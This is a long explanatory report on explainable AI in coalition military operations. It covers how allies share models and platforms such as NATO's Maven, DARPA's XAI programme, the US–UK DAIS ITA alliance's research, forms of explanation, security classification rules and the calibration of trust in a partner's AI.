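# Explainable AI in allied military operations: requirements, evidence and practice

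## Allied forces sharing AI, and what it means to explain an output

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a system produced a given output, or how it behaves in general. Armed forces took an interest because many of their newer systems, such as those that pick out vehicles in aerial images, run on neural networks, which are large arrays of numerical weights that no operator can read. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a research programme on the subject. A US–UK research alliance studied the narrower problem of explainable AI in coalitions, where forces of two or more countries operate together, either in a standing alliance such as NATO or in a temporary grouping. In a coalition, the person who reads an output and the people who built the system often answer to different governments.

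### How coalition forces share AI

A partner-supplied system is an AI system that one country provides and another country's forces use. How much the user receives varies a good deal.

In the lightest arrangement, allies share outputs. One country runs its own model on its own data and passes on the result, such as a marker on a map. A NATO surveillance service is close to this arrangement. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *SINBAD* (2026), it uses daily commercial satellite images to track troops, heavy equipment, aircraft and ships on the alliance's eastern flank. AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, tried something similar on Salisbury Plain in March 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes a shared command hub there, through which the partners exchanged mission data and sensor information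 in near real time.

Sharing a model goes further, because the recipient runs the software itself. Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in December 2023 that UK-provided algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. By July 2025 an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft was using jointly developed algorithms to search for submarines in data from the partners' sonobuoys, which are listening devices dropped into the sea by aircraft. Even close allies guard this data, which reveals what a country can collect, where its buoys are and what it is tracking, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024).

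Partners can also build a model together, and *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019) distinguishes two ways to do this. In data sharing, a partner with enough computing power collects everyone's training data and trains one model on it. In model sharing, each partner trains a model on its own data, and the partners exchange these models and can then fuse them. The usual reasons for exchanging models, given in *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019), are that satellite links in the field are slow and the raw data may be too sensitive to hand over. Either way, the common model picks up patterns that no single country's data contains. A British naval officer, quoted by the Australian Department of Defence (2024), described the aim as supporting one nation's soldiers or sailors with capabilities developed across all three. Those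 soldiers or sailors may then depend on training data that nobody in their own country has seen.

A shared platform is software that several countries use together and can connect to different models. NATO's main example is the Maven Smart System, which it bought from the American company Palantir in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The system connects command and control systems across the alliance and, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), supports any AI model. The suppliers named so far are France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November 2026 that all 32 member nations have access to the system. AFCEA quoted Colonel Arnel David, who runs the project, as saying that the platform limits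 what users can see according to their identity and need-to-know.

Maven is also an example of the last arrangement, the sale, because NATO bought a product that Palantir also supplies to the US military. Smaller sales look more like ordinary software purchases. For example, in a 2023 brochure, the French company Preligens advertised a set of detectors that customers could run on their own premises to find military objects in satellite images.

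The arrangement affects how a force can explain an output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) notes that many explanation methods require no knowledge of a model's internals, provided that someone can feed it chosen inputs and see the outputs. A force with a working copy of the model can use these methods, for example by blacking out part of an image to see whether the label changes. A force that receives only the label has to rely on whatever explanation the supplier attaches.

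### A missile launcher, perhaps

In a hypothetical case, country A's model flags a vehicle in a drone image as a missile launcher. An analyst from country B sees the image and the label and must decide whether to pass the report on. Country A keeps its training images and sensor details secret.

If the analyst passes the report on and the vehicle is a crane truck, a commander may order a strike on it. If the analyst drops the report and the vehicle is a launcher, it stays where it is and may fire. The example is invented but plausible, since Preligens lists surface-to-air and surface-to-surface missile systems in its brochure among the things its detectors find.

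### Forms of explanation

Phillips and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad. An explanation can meet it without being correct or understood, because they treat those as separate tests.

The most familiar form of explanation in image recognition is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that weighed most in the output. B's analyst might see a red patch over the long tube on the vehicle's bed, or over the trees behind it, which would be less reassuring. Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, built such highlighting into a map display for the US–UK alliance, with flags to show which country owned each sensor.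 Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's final score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share. In a clip of a street shooting, the red highlighting fell on the gunman and not on a man walking past.

The system can explain an output with similar training examples, showing the analyst the training images that most resemble the new one, such as three photographs of known launchers. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird identified as a cardinal because it is similar to the cardinals in the training set. The problem in the launcher case is that A wants to keep those photographs secret.

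A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, if the tube had been half as long, the model would have labelled the vehicle a tanker. Counterfactuals need not reveal how a model works inside, and Phillips and colleagues note that this can protect a supplier's intellectual property.

A model made of readable rules can be its own explanation. A decision tree, for example, might label a vehicle a launcher if it has more than three axles and carries a cylinder longer than eight metres. Some researchers hold that models simple enough to read are less accurate, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues review, argues that in many cases they are not. Engineers can also fit a set of rules to the behaviour of an opaque network. These rules approximate the whole model, which makes them a global explanation,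 while a saliency map is a local explanation that covers a single output. Because the rules are an approximation, they may fail on exactly the unusual vehicle that the analyst is worried about.

A confidence estimate, such as "launcher, 80 per cent", gives a degree of certainty but no reason for it, so it is an explanation only under a broad definition. It can still be the most useful thing on the screen if it is well calibrated, meaning that about eight in ten of all vehicles marked 80 per cent should turn out to be launchers. Barrett-Powell and colleagues also want the display to separate two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input, such as a blurred image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when A's training set held no launchers of this type. A second pass by the drone may produce a clearer image, but it will not fill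 a gap in the model's training.

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked about the vehicle, a model might list eight wheels, a lifting arm and camouflage netting, then conclude that it is a launcher. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, from the newsletter projectvail, notes that some people cite this "chain-of-thought" as evidence that these models are easier to explain. But the reasoning is itself an output of the model, and the steps can be sensible without describing the computation that produced the answer.

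Most of these forms raise the same doubt about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. Either can be present without the other. A faithful map of a wrong answer is valuable, because red on the trees gives the analyst a reason to doubt the flag. An unfaithful map that happens to cover the tube makes a guess look like a finding. More detail does not always help, since a complete account of the computation could be perfectly faithful but useless to an analyst with two minutes to decide.

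### Transparency, traceability and reliability

Policy texts often group explainability with other virtues. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI, for instance, cover transparency and verification under the heading "Explainability and Traceability", though reliability has its own entry. The launcher case helps to distinguish these terms.

A is transparent if it tells B that a model produced the flag, what A built the model to do and what kind of data went into it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version and human decisions led to an outcome. An inquiry into a mistaken strike would need it, though the analyst might not need it when making the decision. Reliability is how consistently the system performs as it should under the conditions of use. A's model could be right about 97 flags in 100 without explaining any of them, and a less reliable model could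 give a fluent explanation for every error.

Even specialists use these terms differently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. Phillips and colleagues, also at NIST, use "explanation" for both the how and the why, as does most of the military research. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), a paper from the US–UK alliance, uses "traceability" for links between an explanation and the model's internal states. This meaning is close to faithfulness and has little to do with an audit trail.

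### Who may see the explanation

Governments classify sensitive information at levels such as RESTRICTED and SECRET, according to the damage that disclosure would do. Opening a file requires more than clearance at the right level. The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* states that access to NATO information depends on need-to-know, clearance and a special briefing, regardless of rank.

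Sharing between allies also depends on releasability, which is whether security rules allow a piece of information to go to a particular ally. A specimen letter in *Marking Classified Information*, an American training aid, is marked "SECRET//REL USA, GBR". Suitably cleared Americans and Britons may read it, but a French officer with equivalent clearance may not. The marking NOFORN bars release to all foreign nationals. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complains that reporting from a single source, such as a satellite, often gets this marking by default.

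Originator control means that the supplier of information still decides who may see it after sharing it. *ICPG 710.1*, guidance from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires the originator's advance permission before intelligence with this marking is shared beyond those first cleared to have it. *Surveillance by intelligence services* calls the equivalent between countries the "third party rule" and describes it as the dominant principle of international intelligence cooperation. So even if A sent B's analyst an explanation, the analyst might still need A's consent to show it to a colleague from country C. The company that built the model could not give that consent. Under the UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), for example, only the government or international organisation that owns the information counts as its originator,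 even if a contractor created it.

Security accreditation is formal approval for a system to run on a classified network. It does not establish that the system's outputs are accurate or that its explanations are good. Maven received this approval from NATO's accreditation board in 2026.

### Trust calibration

The main purpose of explanations is to help people rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

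Suppose that 90 of every 100 vehicles flagged by A's model really are launchers. An analyst who passes on every flag forwards ten errors, which is over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs. An analyst who dislikes foreign software and rejects half the flags at random loses about 45 real launchers, which is under-reliance. The overall figure of 90 per cent does not help either analyst find the ten bad flags. The hope is that explanations will make those ten look different, for example by showing red in the wrong place or a low confidence figure. An explanation that only makes the analyst trust the model more does not serve this purpose.

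Judging how far to trust a model is harder in a coalition. An analyst who works with a home-built model for months learns where it goes wrong, but may have no such experience with a partner's model, whose test results may also be secret. Barrett-Powell and colleagues therefore set out to let a person quickly calibrate trust in an AI tool "potentially provided by a different coalition partner". Preece and Cerutti imagine cameras in a foreign marketplace that detect what looks like violence. The system adds a recording of rhythmic chanting and passes the scene to an experienced colleague, who recognises a local dance. The example shows what an explanation might do, but it relies on a well-informed person being available. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) is more cautious, saying that explanations may help people to calibrate their trust but may miscalibrate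 it if they do not suit the task.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of source bear on whether explanations would help B's analyst, and they support different conclusions. Programme papers, in which DARPA and the US–UK alliance set out their research, record why governments paid for explanations and what they hoped to get. They are good evidence of motive, but DARPA and the alliance have a stake in the results. Concept papers, the source of the marketplace scene, describe who in a coalition would need which explanation. They can make a need plausible even if no real person has made a decision with the proposed tool. Barrett-Powell and colleagues had a working display in 2020 but still listed experiments with human participants as future work.

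Only experiments with people can show whether an analyst makes better decisions with a saliency map than without one. People who see both the AI's output and an explanation may do better than people working alone just because the AI is good, so the control group should see the output without the explanation. Computational tests need no participants, but a method could pass them all and still confuse the analyst. Researchers can test faithfulness by altering the model or its input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They can also try to recover secret training data from the explanations, which measures the risk that A would run by releasing them.

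Security rules and policy texts show what officials may release and what governments have promised, though practice can be stricter or laxer than the text. Procurement records, such as tenders and contract notices, are the best place to look for signs that an explainability requirement (a rule, principle, contract term or test criterion that calls for explanations) changed what a force bought. But much of a defence contract is not public, so a published notice that omits such a term is only weak evidence that the contract lacks one.

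## Programme documents: why DARPA and the US–UK alliance funded explanations

In August 2016, DARPA briefed researchers who might seek funding from a new programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, or XAI. Its manager, David Gunning, told them that AI systems offered tremendous benefits, but that "their effectiveness will be limited by the machine's inability to explain its decisions". The programme began in May 2017 and was scheduled to last four years. The US–UK alliance started work in September 2016 and turned to explanations for a different reason. Its purpose was to help coalition forces share data, networks and software, and its researchers concluded that users would have to rely on AI systems that belonged to someone else.

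### DARPA's six questions

Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions a user still has when a system gives an answer without reasons. Two are about a single output: why the system did that, and why it did not do something else. Three are about the system in general: when it succeeds, when it fails and "When can I trust you?" The last is how to correct an error. Gunning treated this one as optional, qualifying it with "perhaps" in the programme's aims and making it "extra credit" in the tests.

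The general questions may matter more than the specific ones to the analyst with the possible missile launcher. If the analyst knows that the model often mistakes crane trucks for launchers, they can doubt the flag without knowing how the model arrived at it.

The stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" makes trust calibration part of that goal.

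DARPA chose two kinds of military work as test problems. One was data analytics, in which an analyst searches a large collection of video, images and text for items of interest. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, traced this problem to intelligence agencies, where analysts must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to report as evidence and which to investigate further. Many of the recommendations are false alarms. The algorithms also suffer from concept drift, in which the patterns they learned stop holding as the world changes, as would happen if an enemy began hiding launchers under civilian tarpaulins.

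In the other problem, autonomy, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on a series of missions. DARPA suggested using a simulated drone. After each mission, the system would explain what it had done, and the operator would use the explanation to decide which tasks to give it next. Gunning wanted the system to explain high-level decisions, such as a choice of route, but not low-level motor control.

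### Models, interfaces and psychology

DARPA divided the research into explainable models, the interfaces that present explanations to users, and the psychology of explanation. Gunning set out three strategies for the models.

The first strategy, deep explanation, was to change a neural network so that it learned features people can recognise, or to train another network to explain the first one's decisions in words. Gunning's 2017 update, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. The second strategy was to use interpretable models, whose structure a person can follow from the start. The third, model induction, was to fit a simpler model to the behaviour of a finished one. Charles River Analytics, an American company, planned to add and remove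 concepts one at a time, record how the system's behaviour changed, and turn the resulting chain of causes into a story for the user.

The interface teams had to decide what to show users. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, proposed written reasons, highlighted data, similar cases and arguments against the answers the system had rejected. Those arguments explain why the system didn't choose another answer, which a saliency map usually doesn't show.

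DARPA paid for psychological research because earlier explainable systems had not explained themselves well enough. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps and could print out each one, but according to Gunning and Aha, users needed more than a summary of a system's inner workings. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition therefore reviewed research on how people explain things to each other and developed a model of the process. In this model, an explanation improves the user's mental model, or idea of how the system behaves. A better mental model leads to better performance, and the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust. Each of these steps is a hypothesis. For example, a user could find an explanation clear and still learn nothing from it about when the system fails.

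Gunning planned tests that would measure users' satisfaction separately from their mental models, performance and trust. Gunning and Aha argued that automatic measures of explainability would not be enough and that the programme needed experiments with people. Some participants would use the system with full explanations, some with partial explanations and some with none. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, and the first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018.

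In a 2016 briefing, Gunning said he expected to fund eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million per team per year, and one more to study the psychology of explanation. DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems, which would have cost a total of $8.8 million to $22 million a year at those rates, though the final contracts may have differed.

### Accuracy against explainability

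Gunning justified the work on models with a chart that plots prediction accuracy against explainability. It places neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. If explainable models were always as accurate as opaque ones, the armed forces could buy the explainable ones, and DARPA would have much less to research. DARPA wanted new techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

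The chart is not based on measurements. Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional", and in 2019 he and Aha wrote only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two qualities.

One of Gunning and Aha's own examples does not fit well with the view that readable models are less accurate. They cite Bayesian rule lists, short chains of if-then statements that an algorithm extracts from data, as an early interpretable model. According to the US–UK alliance's research plan, DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2018*, this method predicted strokes more accurately than a support vector machine, a type of model that Gunning and Aha class as opaque. Cynthia Rudin, who helped invent the method, disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. But the stroke predictor uses medical facts that already mean something to a doctor, while a single pixel in a drone image means nothing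 by itself, so a rule list may not help to find a launcher in one.

DARPA planned to check whether explanations were worth a loss of accuracy. Besides the tests with and without explanations, the evaluation included a leading system that could not produce them. If that system helped users more than the explainable ones did, the explanations would not have made up for the lost accuracy.

### The US–UK alliance and its predecessor

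The alliance grew out of an earlier one, the International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences. In 2006 the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence selected a consortium led by IBM to run it. Imperial College London's *International Technology Alliance formed to drive joint research for U.S. Army* (2006) put its value at up to $135.8 million over a potential ten years, with 25 partners. The four research areas were network theory, security, sensor information, and coalition planning and decision making, with none devoted to explaining AI.

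The earlier alliance did study a related problem, how allies misunderstand each other. Alun Preece, in *The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences*, described a search for methods to detect subtle differences between "culturally similar national partners" as they made decisions together. He later led the project in which the successor alliance began its work on explanations.

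That successor, the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), ran from 2016 to 2021. IBM led it again, with ten universities and the companies Raytheon BBN, Airbus and BAE Systems. Scientists from the US Army Research Laboratory and Dstl worked alongside them. The two governments equally shared the funding of $8 million a year, according to the U.S. Army's *Information science meeting brings together heavy-hitters in Army, academia and industry* (2018). Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning* gives a figure of up to $80 million over ten years, which includes an optional second five years. The alliance ended after the first five, so the basic research probably cost about $40 million.

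At the alliance's launch, the funders talked about information and did not mention explanations. In *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence*, Brady (2016) wrote that adversaries were gaining access to advanced communications and analytics, and that coalitions needed "information superiority" to counter them. Greg Cirincione, who managed the alliance on the American side, wanted hastily formed coalition teams to share data and networks and to reach a common understanding of a situation.

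About 70 researchers and 36 doctoral students took part, according to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021). The report has two totals for external publications, meaning work published outside the alliance's own meetings and reports since September 2016. The text has 461 and a table has 494, made up of 390 conference papers, 98 journal articles and 6 patents. The 461 is probably an older count. The alliance wrote the report in September 2021 and updated it in April 2022, the table includes papers from 2022, and the same sentence on DAIS ITA's archived website has 494 instead of 461. Internal papers, posters, talks and similar items bring the total to 838.

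Most of this output has little to do with explanations. The final report lists roughly 65 achievements, four of them under the heading "Trusted AI", and many of the others concern military networks or ways to train models over poor connections. Government scientists co-wrote 311 of the 838 items.

### Learning the limits of a partner's AI

Explanations were a side issue in the alliance's first plan. DAIS ITA's *Initial Program Plan* proposed software that would combine reports from people, cameras and other sensors, work out what was happening and predict what would happen next. The researchers wanted it to be "auditable and transparent to its users", mainly so that people could work with it. In one example, aerial images show two vehicles stopped in the same place. Software can pick out the vehicles and the people, but a human is more likely to realise that a meeting is under way and should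 be able to tell the system.

By 2018, one of DAIS ITA's twelve research tasks was on interpretable neural networks. In that year's plan, DAIS ITA argued that neural networks are hard to interpret in any setting, and harder in a coalition because partners trust each other to different degrees and have their own policies on what to share. One partner may pass on data in less detail than it holds, or send realistic synthetic data instead. A model trained on such data may perform less well than it appears to, and its user may have no way of knowing why. Training examples are also scarce in a new operation, and an enemy may have tampered with some of them. The researchers hoped that explanations would expose tampering by showing whether a model was using the right features.

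They also thought that the usual explanations gave too little information. If a model mistakes a wooden pole for a person, a heat map can show that its output was based on the pole, but someone who has to correct the model also needs to know which learned features cause the confusion. For other tasks, they accepted in the same plan that a decision-maker may need no explanation and might do better with a more accurate opaque model.

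The next plan put more weight on mistrust and now treated partners as possible attackers as well as suppliers. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2020* (2020) moved the work on neural networks into a project on defending coalitions and added the words "under Incomplete Trust" to its title. The researchers proposed to assign trust values to the models and data that partners supplied by studying how partners behaved and how much data leaked through their models.

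The final report contains the clearest version of the coalition argument. Adversaries change tactics and civilians change behaviour during an operation, so military AI will have to keep learning throughout it. Users will also encounter partners' AI systems, so they need to grasp quickly what such a system can and cannot do before they make a high-stakes decision with it. The alliance proposed that a system should reveal what it knows and what it does not know, in a form that suits the user's role.

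Continued learning matters because it weakens an alternative to explanations, which is to test the partner's system beforehand and give users the results. If the system has learned from new data since the test, the results may no longer apply. For a model that stays fixed, as many do, good test results could meet much of the same need. The alliance's case also rests on reasoning about how coalitions work. DAIS ITA gives no example of an operation in which someone misjudged a partner's AI.

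### Allies in DARPA's documents

DARPA's documents give little evidence that it was also responding to a coalition need, although the two programmes overlapped in time and used similar language. The 2016 briefing does not mention allies or coalitions. Gunning used the word "partners" for the machines, which he called "artificially intelligent partners". His closest reference to other countries was a suggestion that some test problems might grow into an open, international competition. Gunning and Aha based the two problem areas on the interests of the US Department of Defense. In his 2017 update, Gunning listed medicine, finance, law and transport alongside the military as fields that needed explanations.

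The update names foreign researchers on the programme's teams, from the universities of Edinburgh, Amsterdam, Toronto and Guelph and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. They were there to develop the technology, and India does not belong to NATO, so their inclusion looks more like a search for good researchers than an effort to help allies.

The alliance's researchers saw the programmes as separate too. In their 2018 plan, they called their focus "distinct from" DARPA's because they were studying coalitions in which rules restrict the flow of information, though they hoped to collaborate. Ideas could still have passed between the programmes, because UCLA, Stanford, the University of Massachusetts and Raytheon BBN belonged to the alliance and also had people on DARPA teams.

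DARPA's methods can still be useful to a coalition, but some depend on the supplier's help. Whoever trains a model has to build in deep explanation or a readable structure, so country B could use these only if country A had included them. For model induction, B would need only a working copy of the launcher detector.

The alliance had far less money for such problems than DARPA had for explanations in general. If the alliance had split its $8 million a year equally among the twelve tasks in the 2018 plan, each would have received about $670,000, less than DARPA expected to pay any single team.

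## Conceptual studies: who needs an explanation and how partners come to trust a system

The alliance's researchers spent part of their budget developing a theory of explanation in coalitions. In papers from 2018 to 2021, they asked who needs an explanation, what it should contain and what kind of system could produce it. They tested some of the software but not its effect on military users, so most of the theory is based on reasoning and invented scenarios.

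### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, started from the view that a system can be interpretable only to particular people, not in general. They distinguished an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding a person takes from it. The same heat map can be clear to the engineer who trained the model but useless to an analyst who has never seen one. They sorted the people around a system into six roles to work out what each needs. The table applies these roles to the launcher case and adds a commander from a third country, C.

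| Role | Definition | In the launcher case | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds the system or owns it | Engineers at a company in country A, and A's defence ministry | Why the model confuses launchers with crane trucks, so that they can improve it |
| Operator | Gives the system inputs and receives its outputs | B's analyst | Which parts of the image led to the label |
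| Executor | Makes a decision using the outputs | C's commander | Whether the evidence justifies a strike |
| Decision-subject | Bears the effects of the decision | The people in the vehicle | Why they became a target |
| Data-subject | Has personal data in the training set | Anyone identifiable in A's training images | What A holds about them and how it affects the outputs |
| Examiner | Tests, audits or investigates the system | An inquiry with members from A, B and C | What the system showed at the time, and whether it would do so again |

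One of the paper's own scenarios is similar. A coalition uses a machine-learning system, parts of which may belong to several partners, to find a person it intends to kill or capture. Military analysts operate the system, the mission commander gives the order, and a tribunal may examine the order afterwards.

Tomsett and colleagues thought that highlighted image regions or short written reasons might help operators, who may also have to query the system to answer the commander's questions. A commander who does not use the system directly has little need for details of how it works internally, but knows about the model only through the operator. If B's analyst leaves a doubtful heat map out of the report, C's commander cannot take it into account.

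Some of these people have conflicting goals. A launcher crew that understood the model could use that knowledge to hide from it, while the driver of a crane truck would want the model's mistake exposed. Tomsett and colleagues leave the conflict of goals in their military scenario "as an exercise for the reader". In general, they expect a system's owner to decide how much each role may see. In a coalition, A would therefore decide what B's analyst learns, within the limits of its security rules.

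The examiner's needs are the hardest to meet. An inquiry needs either a stored copy of the original explanation or a system that can generate an identical one later. Generating it again is hard if the model keeps learning, as the alliance expected military AI to do, because A would have to preserve the version that flagged the vehicle.

In another 2018 paper, the five researchers who devised the roles proposed serving all six with a single three-layer package of information. As Preece, Cerutti and colleagues describe it, each recipient would open the package as far as their role required. The bottom layer ties the explanation to the model's internal states. The middle layer gives reasons that a person can follow, such as a long tube on a four-axle chassis. The top layer refers to policies or agreed definitions, to give the recipient confidence that the system generally behaves as it should.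 This could suit a coalition, since A could release the middle layer and withhold the bottom one, although B would then have to take A's word that the reasons matched the computation.

Roles are a rough guide to what people need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes as too coarse and too static, and for confusing what people know with what they need to know. A new recruit and a specialist in missile units may both be operators, but only the specialist will notice that the heat map highlights the wrong part of a launcher. An analyst who starts to log the model's mistakes is already doing some of an examiner's work.

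### Showing what a model has not learned

A model's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, and users normally learn it through experience. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argued that coalition users may have no chance to learn this boundary. A coalition can form quickly, and the AI services available to an analyst will change with the analyst's location and the state of the network. There is also no time to label enough new data to retrain the models as the enemy's behaviour changes. The analyst therefore has to judge each output separately, when both the model and the input are unfamiliar.

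They proposed that a system should give the user both an explanation and an estimate of its uncertainty. The explanation shows what the model has learned, and the estimate shows which cases that learning does not cover.

The estimate should separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when an image resembles the training images but lacks the details that distinguish one class from another. For example, a launcher and a crane truck can look alike from above when the tube and boom are folded flat. More training data will not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so it shrinks with more data. It is high when an image looks unlike anything in the training set.

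In their example, an analyst checks why a neural network labelled a vehicle as it did and finds that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns on all its vehicle types, so the label may well be wrong. A second vehicle then appears with a pattern that was not in the training data. This time the network outputs high epistemic uncertainty, which warns the analyst not to rely on the label. An explanation alone could mislead here, because a heat map would still highlight something even if the network had no sound basis for its answer.

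Tomsett and colleagues admit the example is "somewhat contrived". The explanation of the first label helps only because the analyst knows more about enemy paint than the model's creators did. Someone without that knowledge might accept camouflage as a good reason for the label.

### Ten checks or a thousand

Epistemic uncertainty also applies to a model's overall reliability. Suppose B's analysts test A's detector on ten vehicles they have identified by other means, and it is right about nine of them. Ten cases are too few to conclude that its reliability is 0.90.

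A standard way to allow for this is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the checks. After *s* correct results in *n* checks, the estimated reliability is

*m* = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

and its standard deviation, a measure of how far the true value may lie from the estimate, is

√[*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 3)].

For 9 correct results in 10, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. For 900 in 1,000, the estimate is 901/1,002, or 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The chance that the detector's true reliability is below 0.80 is roughly one in three after ten checks and negligible after a thousand.

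To judge how likely a single flag is to be correct, the analyst needs only the estimate, which is 83 per cent in one case and 90 per cent in the other. The standard deviation matters for deciding what to do next. With only ten checks, the analyst should look for a second source before passing on a flag that could lead to a strike, and should tell the commander that the figure is provisional. Recording every outcome is also worthwhile, because each one can change the estimate a good deal. If three of the next ten flags are wrong, it falls from 83 to 77 per cent.

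The same bad run would move the estimate for the well-tested detector only from 0.899 to 0.897. Its analyst can treat one error in ten as a known rate and focus on finding the flags most likely to be wrong. These estimates assume that the detector's reliability stays constant and that the checked vehicles are a fair sample of those it will be used on. If the enemy repaints its launchers, the thousand old checks are a poor guide and the count should start again.

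Evidential learning, one of the methods that Tomsett and colleagues discuss, applies similar mathematics to a single image. The network produces an amount of evidence for each possible label, and a small total means high epistemic uncertainty. But the network estimates this evidence rather than counting real checks, so it can be wrong too. Training is also more complicated because it requires artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs. Some other methods need more computing power for every output, which is a drawback on the small devices that coalition forces might carry.

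Even a good estimate may not help if people misread it. Tomsett and colleagues note that people reason poorly with probabilities and may do better with frequencies, such as "17 wrong in 100". They also cite a research survey that found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. Their proposal to display this uncertainty therefore posed a technical challenge and relied on a hypothesis about how users would respond.

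### Readable rules on top of neural networks

A heat map highlights parts of one input, but the meaning of an event can depend on several things happening at different places and times. The alliance's researchers therefore proposed combining neural networks with readable rules, an approach known as neuro-symbolic. The networks would detect simple events, such as the sound of an explosion, and the rules would determine whether these together formed a complex event, such as a bomb attack.

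Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020), in *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, showed how a user could define a bomb attack by linking an explosion and a siren on a screen and setting limits on time and distance. The software turns this diagram into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic rules. Barrett-Powell and colleagues built a map display that draws lines from a complex event to the simple events behind it and can also show the reasoning that connects them.

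Saliency can highlight the moment of the bang in a recording, but it cannot show why a bang followed by a siren counts as an attack when a bang alone does not. A rule shows this connection. It can also show which condition was missing when the system did not report an attack, which helps users answer Gunning's question about why the system did not do something else.

Users can also correct such a system without retraining its neural networks, a property that Braines and colleagues call tellability. In their example, a general-purpose activity detector processes footage from a nightclub camera and keeps reporting shot-putting and hammer-throwing. The user marks both as normal for that camera, and later stages of the system ignore them. This correction is quick and easy to understand, but the system might then ignore someone throwing a grenade, because the detector could classify that as shot-putting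 too.

*A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (2020) reports that a system combining a neural network with rules performed better than a simple neural network. In *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream*, Roig Vilamala, Xing and colleagues (2021) trained the network and the rules together, and the system could still learn when a moderate share of the training labels were wrong.

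But someone has to know the pattern in advance and write the rule. A bomb rule that requires a siren will fail in a district with no ambulances. Barrett-Powell and colleagues connected their platform to a program that learns rules from data, which may ease this problem. The rules also explain only the last part of the process. If the network mistakes a firework for a bomb, the rule will repeat the mistake and appear to justify it, and the analyst will still need a way to question the original detection. Braines and colleagues planned to test their system with online volunteers and with specialists such as intelligence analysts, but had not yet designed the experiments.

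### Explanations, training and a track record

The alliance argues for explanations on the assumption that partners often cannot get to know each other's systems before they need them. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) examined the same problem in terms of alliance politics and proposed different remedies.

Lin-Greenberg argues that AI strains alliance decisions partly because it speeds up operations. Allies have different interests and need time to negotiate, but a system that finds a mobile launcher may give them only minutes before it moves. Leaders may also hesitate to act on a system's conclusion if they cannot see how the system reached it. Trust in AI also differs between nations. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey, though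 these figures may not hold for military officers. Enemies can also use AI to turn allies against each other, for example with a fake video of one leader threatening to abandon another.

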